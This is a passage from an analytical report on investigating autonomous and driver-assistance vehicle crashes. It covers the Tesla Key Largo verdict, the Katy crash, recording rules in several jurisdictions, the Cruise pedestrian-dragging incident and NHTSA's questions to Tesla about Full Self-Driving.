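The snapshot could not answer the fourth question, where the behaviour came from. To answer the fifth, what change would have prevented the crash, the plaintiffs relied mostly on other evidence. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* summarises the two design theories that Bloom allowed to go to trial: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and it did too little to keep them attentive. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot after repeated inattention. He often cleared them by putting the car in Park and then back into Drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. That argument required Tesla's record of McGee's behaviour, but not an account of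 the software's reasoning.

Even with a complete log, the warnings were open to dispute. In its motion, Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before impact. According to the undisputed facts, the car warned McGee about 66 seconds before impact that cruise control would not brake, then gave no further alert until Autopilot shut off. Both accounts can be right only if most of the five warnings came in the first nine of the 75 seconds Tesla chose.

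### The verdict and the appeal

Smith told the jury that the video was "amazingly helpful" because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

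Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because of the fight over the data. It argued that what a company does with data after a crash cannot make the car more or less defective, which is a fair point about the legal elements of the claim. It also complained that Bloom had ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs present it in closing arguments as a sign of a guilty conscience. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", so mislaying the snapshot may have hurt Tesla more than the data in it did.

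Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business-backed groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, including one from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia joined them. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the three states want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

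### Katy, 2026: one pedal reading

A much simpler record settled the main question in another Tesla crash. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had engaged the driver-assistance system. But data recovered from the car indicated that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla had given the same account four days after the crash, according to Covering Katy News.

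Investigators could tell from an ordinary control log who was demanding that speed, without knowing what the neural network had computed. The log was also useful evidence against the driver's own account, much as the streaming records were at Tempe.

The log does not settle everything, though. According to the headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026), a human was steering, but the NTSB's preliminary report mentions only the accelerator. The difference matters because at Key Largo the car kept steering while McGee pressed the pedal. A record of the force on the steering wheel could probably show whether the driver was steering, again without any account of the network. That would still leave open the driver's reasons for flooring the pedal, and whether the car should be designed to obey a fully pressed accelerator on a short residential street.

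Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and Avila's family has sued him and Tesla (ABC13 Houston, *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver*, 2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its final report is expected 12 to 24 months after the investigation began (Transport Topics, *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*).

### What US rules require

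Tesla designed the collision snapshot for its own purposes, and no federal recording rule required it. The federal rule for crash recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, covers a much smaller device, the event data recorder, which is usually part of the airbag controller. Manufacturers of light vehicles do not have to install one under this rule, but if they do, it must store certain fields in a set format.

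The recorder saves data when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 150 milliseconds. A collision with a pedestrian may do neither. The required fields include:

- the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the last five seconds;
- the change in speed during the impact, 100 times a second;
- the driver's seat belt status and the timing of the front airbags.

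Recording the steering angle is optional. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that extends the pre-crash record to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, and set September 1, 2027 as the compliance date for most manufacturers. At McGee's speed, the car traveled about 45 feet between readings under the old rule and would travel nine under the new one. Even a 20-second record would miss the alert that cruise control would not brake. Neither version of the rule has a field for a detected stop sign or pedestrian, or for a planned path.

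Investigators can still use these recorders to answer basic questions. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas in 2021, the NTSB used the recorder and an examination of the steering wheel to establish that both front seats were occupied and that the car had reached 67 mph. Investigators can read the recorders without the manufacturer's cooperation, because Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a reading tool commercially available. The data belong to the car's owner or lessee under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, and others generally need consent or a court order to access them. Exceptions include federal safety investigations.

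NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes but does not specify what they must record. It covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that were in use within 30 seconds of a crash. Under the third amendment, in effect from June 16, 2025, companies have five days to report crashes that involve, for instance, a death, a trip to hospital or a deployed airbag. The form has fields for the car's speed before the crash, the hardware and software versions, and the kinds of data available, such as video, so NHTSA may learn from a report that a useful record exists without receiving the record itself. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the written narrative confidential.

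California goes further for automated driving systems. Section 38750 of its Vehicle Code requires a separate mechanism that captures the autonomous technology's sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision and stores it in a read-only format. The data must be kept for three years. The law therefore requires preserving something close to a network's inputs, although it does not specify the resolution or rate. It would not have covered McGee's car, because Autopilot is only a driver-assistance system.

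### What UN, Chinese and European rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. It has been in force since January 2021 in countries that apply it. It requires a "data storage system for automated driving", which records when certain events happen: activation, deactivation and the reason for it, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, and a detected collision. Each entry includes the date, the time accurate to one second, and a way to identify the software version. The system must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates to six months of use.

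Such a list would quickly settle a dispute like the one in Katy, because it shows whether the driver overrode the system with the accelerator or the steering wheel. It would be of almost no help in explaining why a car failed to brake for a woman it had detected. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, with its own data-storage requirements.

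China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024 took effect for newly approved models on January 1, 2026. It, too, covers automated driving but not driver assistance. It requires a record of listed events and a continuous record from about 15 seconds before a collision to five seconds after. The recorded data cover the driving environment, the car's motion, the state of the system and the actions of the people inside. Of the vehicle rules discussed here, it comes closest to requiring an answer to the second question.

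The European Union's two general laws matter more for robots than for cars. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements don't apply directly to motor vehicles, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval law. For AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery, the requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

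The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is more specific. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must be able to record data on their safety-related decision-making, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions installed after sale must remain available for five years. The regulation does not list which data fields to record, so a factory robot's maker could meet the first requirement in many ways. It does not require a recorder as thorough as the "ethical black box" that Winfield and colleagues have proposed for robots.

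| Rule | Duration | Sampling rate | Perception outputs | Software version | Model weights | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | 5 s before the crash; 20 s under the 2024 rule | 2 per second; then 10 | No | No | No | Owner; others by consent, court order or legal exception |
| US Standing General Order | No recording duty | None | No | Reported | No | NHTSA; the public sees an edited version |
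| California section 38750 | At least 30 s before the collision | Not set | Sensor data | No | No | Not set |
| UN Regulation 157 | 2,500 entries | One entry per event | No | Yes | No | Depends on national law |
| China GB 44497 | About 15 s before to 5 s after | Set by field | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on other law |
| EU AI Act | Logs kept six months | Not set | Not specified | Not specified | No | Provider; authorities on request |
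| EU Machinery Regulation | One year for decision data; five for versions | Not set | Not specified | Safety software | No | Authorities on request |

### Inputs and weights

To rerun a network exactly as it ran before a crash, an expert needs its inputs and its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. California's law comes closest to preserving the inputs, but none of the rules in the table explicitly requires anyone to keep the weights.

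Several rules require a version number, which is useful only if the company still has that version. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, also requires a register of versions with data for checking their integrity. An investigator could use the register to confirm that an archived network was the one in the car, but the register does not preserve the network itself.

The AI Act has a more promising provision. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a robot's network and discarding the old weights without giving notice would arguably break that rule. But the rule requires only notice, and like the logging articles, it does not apply directly to cars.

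In the United States, the general duty to preserve evidence can cover a network's weights as well as files, but it begins only when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation. That is usually immediately after a death, but after a minor collision it may be months later, when routine updates have already replaced the network in the car. Even after a fatal crash, an update could replace the copy in the wreck. At the Florida service centre, switching on the computer could have started one.

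## San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi that misjudged what it had hit

In the Key Largo case, the victims' lawyers waited years for the car's record, but Cruise had the full data from its San Francisco crash within about nine hours. The data included nine camera views and the software's labels and predictions, so engineers could reconstruct almost step by step how a driverless car came to drag a woman along the street. Parts of the explanation are still missing, either because Cruise blacked them out or because nobody looked for them.

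The main technical source is Exponent's December 2023 root cause analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed in redacted form with California's utilities commission. Philip Koopman, the engineer who commented on Tesla's crash data after the Key Largo case, put the scattered timings from that analysis into one sequence and disputed several of its conclusions in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

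### The sequence

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green and both cars started across the intersection. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

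The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Slowing for the red light | The software labels the woman a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk; 0.2 seconds later the software predicts that she will cross the car's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −4.8 | About 15 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision |
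| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | Tracking drops out; correct labels recur intermittently until −0.3 |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; last moment at which braking could avoid contact |
| −0.41 | Not given | The software predicts an imminent collision with something unidentified |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
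| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Not given | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts to move again |
| 5.8 | 7.7 at most | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her 20 feet |

### Could the car have avoided her?

Cruise's software was modular. A neural network predicted where people and vehicles would go, and separate planning software chose the car's path and speed. Exponent calls the network "end-to-end", but it handled only prediction. Its early prediction that the woman would clear the lane before the car arrived was correct. The problem was that the planner, acting on this prediction, more than doubled the car's speed while she was still in front of it.

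Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's vehicle code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to reduce speed or take "any other action" that safeguards the pedestrian. Because the code allows that alternative, a breach is not certain. If the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.5, and would have had around two seconds before reaching her, instead of 0.8.

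The software missed another chance at 4.8 seconds. It had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan and compared each with the Cruise car's planned path, but it did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide with each other. Cruise employees later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into the next lane is quite foreseeable, and that the software didn't need to predict where she would land because slowing down would have been enough.

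The woman then spent 1.7 seconds on the Nissan's hood and roof, and the Cruise car's software could no longer track her steadily. When she landed in front of the Cruise car, the software detected occupied space but could not track the object accurately. It was programmed to assume that such an object might be a person, so it braked, but too late to slow the car by more than 0.5 mph before impact.

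Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided contact if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact. That was the moment she landed, so the car would have needed to react instantly. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) accepts that some delay may be unavoidable but argues that even a slightly quicker response would have reduced the harm. Exponent said that earlier braking might have softened the impact but did not calculate by how much.

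Exponent's broader conclusion is harder to accept. It wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, when the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Even after a half-second delay, it could have stopped in the remaining distance by braking gently, at less than 2 metres per second squared. Cruise redacted part of the stopping-distance analysis, which may explain Exponent's conclusion.

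The comparison with human drivers is better supported. Exponent assumed that a person needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake, so an ordinary driver in the same position would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman objects that Exponent switched standards, judging the car as a capable machine when it accelerated towards a pedestrian based on a prediction, but by human reaction times when she landed in front of it. In its public summary, Cruise dropped Exponent's "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

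### How a run-over became a side impact

After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on the type of object, the estimated severity and where the object had hit the car. In making this choice, it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, including objects it could not identify, so the label "pedestrian" would have made no difference after the impact. Exponent therefore ruled out the intermittent labels as a contributing factor in the dragging. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, a stable label might have saved the victim.

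The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just beforehand. By then the woman was so close that the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

The software classified the collision as a side impact, so it began an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop, and the car drove on.

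Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor, and Cruise says the map error was "not a leading cause". It is difficult to see why the two errors should rank differently under the counterfactual test that investigators normally use, because with a correct map the car would apparently have stayed where it was despite the wrong impact type. Koopman also puts little weight on the map, because maps will always contain errors and a car that might have someone underneath it should not depend on a map.

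Koopman also writes that the software "essentially forgot" it had hit a pedestrian. That is consistent with the software losing track of the pedestrian, but Exponent's description of the rules suggests a worse problem. The software still classed the object as a possible person, and the rules allowed the car to move off after hitting one from the side.

Several other signals could have stopped the car. The anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel went over her. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. The car finally stopped because of another misdiagnosis. According to Luu, a blogger who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software flagged a failed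 wheel-speed sensor because one wheel was spinning against her leg. Without that error, the car could have driven up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistance workers, who could advise a driverless car but not steer it, were unable to intervene in time. The car connected to their centre in Arizona within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their guidance before moving at all. That rule would have prevented the dragging whatever the software had concluded about the impact, and engineers could have written it without understanding the tracking failure.

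### Working as built

Exponent inspected the car and reviewed its 19 work orders, including one for recalibrating a camera on the morning of the crash. It found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this finding as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", a term from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in what the designers specified or in what the machine can do, so a machine may match its design and still be dangerous in a situation the design does not handle.

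Investigators usually find a faulty part by comparing each part with its specification, but here each part might have passed. The lidar measured what was in its view, the collision detector used the latest track it had, and the pull-over routine ran when its conditions were met. The danger came from the way these parts depended on each other. The decision to drive on after hitting someone relied on a position estimate that was least reliable for a person right against the bumper. To find out why the designers accepted that, investigators need the hazard analyses and test plans, because examining the car can't provide that information.

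Comparing a part with its specification barely works for learned components. An engineer can specify how often a network should detect pedestrians on a test set, but nobody can list every image of a leg that it must recognise. A network that misses a pair of legs under a car has not broken down in any ordinary sense, so investigators can conclude very little about the learned parts of the system from a finding of "no software fault". That finding also depends on what counts as a fault, since Exponent reported no contributing fault even though the map was plainly wrong.

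This is easier to handle under recall law. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that all 950 of its driverless systems had the defect. That is consistent with Exponent's finding, since a problem in the design would be present in every copy.

### Why did the software lose her legs?

The most obvious unanswered question is why the car briefly detected the legs in the side camera's images but did not track them. Koopman infers that the training data probably did not include legs protruding from under a car, which is plausible, but the unredacted text does not establish it. The brief detection suggests other explanations. The network may have recognised the legs in too few frames for the tracking software to start a track, or the software may have discarded detections so close to the car's own body as noise. More training images would address the gap Koopman suspects but might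 not fix either of these other problems.

Some of the answer may be in the parts of Exponent's analysis that Cruise withheld as confidential business information. Cruise blacked out two whole subsections, including their titles. Judging by their place in the document, one covers how the software interpreted the last seconds before impact and the other covers the seconds after. Cruise also redacted the direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her and the reasons behind the pull-over criteria. Smith notes that Cruise even concealed the number of cameras on the car, and asks what it could gain by that.

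NHTSA put many of the right questions to the company directly. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), sent that November, the agency asked Cruise, among other things:

- why its system had failed to detect or correctly classify any road user throughout a conflict;
- how well it could identify people who had fallen, and objects outside the view of some sensors;
- how it responded to imminent conflicts between other road users;
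- why the car had moved again with the woman underneath, and whether its requirements and tests had covered such a case before the crash.

The agency also wanted video synchronised with the software's labels, predicted paths and planned paths. NHTSA's *ODI Response* (2023) records that the agency gave Cruise until February 19, 2024 for most answers because staff had to review the data by hand. The agency's public closing summary does not explain the tracking failure, though Cruise may well have explained it in confidence.

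Exponent did not review Cruise's safety systems or culture, and said that limited time had kept it from evaluating every relevant aspect of the software. Quinn Emanuel left safety to people with engineering expertise. Neither firm, both hired by Cruise, had to establish whether anyone at the company had foreseen a person under the car and accepted the risk. NHTSA came closer to that question by requesting risk assessments in its letter, but it did not specifically request the training data, the network's weights or its activations. Activations from the side camera's network, if Cruise could still have recomputed them, might have shown whether the information about her legs was present in the network and got lost later.

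Accounts differ on how the car hit her. According to Exponent, she was lying face down in the lane before impact, and the recall describes a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". But according to notes of an interview with a remote assistance worker, she was "flung onto hood of AV", and Koopman accepts that account. Detecting a collision with a person on the hood is a different problem from detecting one with a person lying on the road. Quinn Emanuel learned of this worker and one other only after Cruise had laid off almost a quarter of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

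Koopman's criticisms, like the official account, were made without independent data. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and engineers. Koopman had to assume that the redacted passages did not contradict the visible ones, and he advises readers to presume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. He and Exponent disagree mostly about which standard to apply and seldom about what the log contained.

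### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved on after its first stop. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators that day. In those briefings, Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video over a faulty internet connection and did not mention the dragging. It sent NHTSA the video at 1:40 p.m. and a written crash report within an hour, but neither that report nor the ten-day report mentioned the dragging. Only the 30-day report, filed after California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, described it. Smith notes that GM had urged Cruise to include it.

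The omission delayed the state's inquiry. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not obtain a copy of the full video until October 13, and Cruise's cars were still carrying passengers in the meantime. The omission also distracted Cruise from the cause. Luu records that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, proposed simulating what the Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful". The simulation might have helped Cruise's reputation, but it would not have explained why the car had driven on.

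Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). The Justice Department credited the company with publishing its internal findings and making witnesses available. In a separate consent order, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, and Cruise amended four earlier crash reports that lacked details of what its system had done.

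### What the recall changed

The November 2023 recall covered only the software's collision detection subsystem. Cruise said the update would have kept the car stationary after it hit the woman, but did not say how. The new version might estimate the position of an impact more accurately, or it might keep the car still after any collision with a possible person. The second would be safer because it would work even if the software misjudged the position.

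Cruise did not address the decisions before the impact in its recall report. It described no changes to how its cars accelerated towards people in crosswalks, reacted to a collision in the next lane or kept track of someone who had just been hit. It also did not mention the map error.

Cruise searched its driving records, simulated comparable situations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be about 39% if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one in 100 million. One crash is too little evidence to establish the rate, but it fits the higher rate much better.

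In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars drove around pedestrians generally, a much wider subject than the recall. Cruise eventually identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car had taken avoiding action in all five. The agency then closed the case, citing the recall and Cruise's having no cars left on public roads.

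## Tesla Full Self-Driving, 2024–2026: the questions a regulator puts to the manufacturer

After the San Francisco crash, NHTSA asked Cruise why its system had failed to detect or correctly classify road users. It has since asked Tesla longer and more exact questions about Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance system that the driver in Katy had engaged. One NHTSA inquiry covers cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane, and another covers crashes in glare, fog and dust. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep much of what it wrote in reply confidential, but NHTSA publishes its own letters, so anyone can read what a regulator wants to know about a car that relies on neural networks.

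### Thirty seconds before a red light

NHTSA opened the inquiry into traffic violations, numbered PE25012, in October 2025. By then it had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light, in some cases apparently after stopping completely. Other drivers complained that FSD had crossed into oncoming lanes, gone straight on from a turn-only lane, or displayed the wrong signal on the car's screen.

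Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at that intersection, but does not describe how. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the same fault could remain at other intersections, whereas a general change to how FSD reads signals would help drivers elsewhere too.

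A car that stops at a red light and then drives through it could have gone wrong in several ways, all of which would look the same in a bystander's video. FSD may have stopped for another reason and never registered the red light. It may have registered red and then changed its reading to green, perhaps because it read a signal meant for the next lane. Or it may have registered red throughout and driven through anyway.

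The timeline that NHTSA requested that December could help to separate these cases. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked for one for every known or alleged crash. It was to start 30 seconds before the first violation and end with the last violation, the driver's takeover or the crash, whichever came latest. At 45 mph, a car covers almost 2,000 feet in that time. Many of the 14 kinds of entry describe the car and its driver, such as stops, turn signals, pedal use and hands on the wheel. The most revealing ones concern the software:

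- how it perceived and classified the signals, signs and lane markings ahead, whether it was right, and whether its perception conflicted with the map;
- which movement and target lane it planned;
- what it displayed to the driver about the signals and about its plan;
- which alerts it gave and for what purpose.

Tesla can't tell from the software's labels alone whether it perceived the scene correctly. Someone has to compare the labels with the video or with records from the traffic signal. A car may have two conflicting descriptions of the same lane, which is why the map entry matters and why NHTSA also asked how FSD resolves such conflicts.

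NHTSA then asked Tesla for its assessment of the alleged defect, including the causal factors, "failure mechanism" and "failure mode", without defining these terms. Engineers usually call the way something fails its mode, and the process that produces the failure its mechanism. A brake hose may burst (the mode) because its rubber has perished (the mechanism). These terms suit physical parts better than neural networks. In the same letter, NHTSA asked about changes to the component's "material composition", a request probably left over from inquiries into physical parts. NHTSA did not specify what kind of answer it would accept for a learned policy, so Tesla could answer that FSD read the wrong signal, that the training recordings contained too few such intersections, or that particular internal computations led from the image to the decision to go.

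### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the visibility inquiry in October 2024 as PE24031, covering four crashes. By March 2026, when the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, it covered nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury.

FSD relies entirely on cameras to observe the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, this software had missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and that in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Losing track of a vehicle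 is a different failure from never detecting it, because the system had the information and did not keep it, much as happened with Uber's software at Tempe.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, under the agency's crash-reporting order, and began developing an update to the degradation software the day after that report. Tesla later estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. The claim is weak because a slightly earlier alert might count as an effect even if the car still crashed, and NHTSA does not describe how Tesla made the estimate. But it is somewhat more credible than Uber's simulation after Tempe because it is unflattering to Tesla, which apparently expected no effect in the other six crashes.

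The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A search for "degraded visibility" could also miss the crashes NHTSA is looking for, because if the software fails to detect glare, the car may record nothing about it. Someone would have to find those crashes by watching video.

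NHTSA has narrowed the suspected defect. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (NHTSA, 2024) described it as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to poor visibility. Since March 2026, NHTSA has defined it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) specified that the driver must have "sufficient time to respond". The narrower defect should be easier to prove, because NHTSA can compare when visibility dropped with when the alert came, without explaining how FSD chose its path.

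In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter with 24 requests, NHTSA asked Tesla for four delays for each kind of poor visibility, such as fog or glare. These are the times from when the condition first comes into view to when FSD recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

In a rough example, a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle hidden by dust. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop. At 65 mph the car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so to prevent a crash, the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. If the cameras first register the dust five seconds before the car would reach the vehicle, the software has only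 1.4 seconds to recognise the problem and warn the driver.

NHTSA also asked which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all. For each crash, it asked for the video with and without annotations, a recreation of what the screen would have displayed, and a rendering of the planned path with the relevant road users. It asked whether Direct Photon-Count Capability, a change in camera processing, would have improved the car's detection and response. Tesla had said publicly in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

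Other requests concern Tesla's decisions. NHTSA asked for the background to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" and for Tesla's reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about changes made to reduce false detections of poor visibility, including any increase in missed detections. Worry about false alarms also led to Uber's one-second braking delay and Ford's rule about stationary vehicles.

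### Sorting the requests

The table sorts 16 of the main requests from the December and July letters under the five questions. A request presupposes a named intermediate result if Tesla can answer it only when its software produces an output such as "red light", "vehicle ahead" or "planned lane".

| Question | Presupposes a named result | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | None | Speed and stops; the driver's steering and pedal use; alerts given |
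| What did the system register? | Signals, signs and lanes perceived; whether it was right; conflicts with the map; delay in recognising poor visibility; annotated video | None |
| Why did it act as it did? | Planned movement and lane; conflicts between display and plan; rendering of the planned path | Failure mechanism |
| Where did the behaviour come from? | Training data for the degradation software | Background to "Radar Saves Us" |
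| What would have prevented it? | Whether photon counting would have improved object detection | Whether an attentive driver could have intervened |

Ten of the 16 items assume that the system produces named results, including all those under the second question. The total depends on how finely the items are divided, but NHTSA writes to Tesla largely as though FSD were a modular system. For a network that produced only steering and speed commands, Tesla could still supply logs, alerts and video, but would have nothing to enter under "classification of traffic signals".

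The training-data request goes further than anything NHTSA specifically requested from Cruise. It covers two versions of the degradation software, which judges visibility. Tesla calls them "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asked how large their datasets were, how many examples contained fog, glare or dust, where Tesla had set the threshold for a warning, and how often the software was right and wrong. NHTSA also asked for ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers a warning. The NTSB published nothing comparable about the classifier in the Tempe crash. NHTSA did not ask Tesla for the same figures on whatever network chooses the car's path.

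### What a logged "red light" proves

Tesla said that version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced hand-written code for city streets with a single end-to-end network trained on video. FSD evidently still has some named outputs, since it displays the state of traffic signals on the screen and Tesla could tell from its records that the software had lost or missed a vehicle ahead.

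What matters for an investigator is what the car does with such an output. An output *drives* the action if the part that chooses the action takes it as an input, so that changing the output can change what the car does. It *accompanies* the action if the network computes it for a screen or a log and nothing that controls the car uses it. Suppose that a car runs a red light, and that its log contains a label for the signal:

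| Logged label | If the label drives the action | If the label accompanies the action |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | The car read the light correctly, and the fault came later, in planning or control | The network had enough information to tell that the light was red, but the path may have depended on something else |
| "Green" | The wrong label probably explains the action, and a better detector might fix it | The label and the path may be wrong for the same reason or for different ones, and correcting the label would change only the display |

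An investigator who assumes the wrong design could therefore clear the part that failed or recommend a repair that does nothing. The car might also have a mixed design, in which the network chooses the path by itself but a hand-written rule stops the car whenever the label is "red", or the planning part uses both the label and the raw images. One way to find out is to change the label while replaying the recording and see whether the planned path changes. Researchers have run related tests on robot policies.

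NHTSA's published letters and summaries do not establish which of FSD's outputs drive its actions. Tesla answered a similar question in an earlier inquiry, PE16007, when it wrote that its driver-assistance system used radar and camera signals "to determine when to" warn of a collision or apply emergency braking. Investigators would know how to interpret FSD's traffic-light label if Tesla made a similar statement about it and someone could test that statement. NHTSA seems to be aware of the problem, because its December letter asked about conflicts between what FSD indicates and the response it plans. Such conflicts can also occur in a modular system, for example if the screen updates late, but they are one of the few visible signs that a displayed output may accompany an action without causing it.

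The distinction probably matters less in the poor-visibility crashes. If glare washes out the camera image, both the label and the path are based on missing information, however Tesla connected them. The distinction matters most when the image was clear and the car still did the wrong thing, which may have happened in some of the red-light cases.

In a supervised car, an output can affect safety even if it doesn't influence how the car drives. A driver who sees a red light correctly displayed on the screen may reasonably expect the car to stop. If the car's path does not depend on that output, the accurate display still misleads the driver about what the car will do next.

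### Tesla's position

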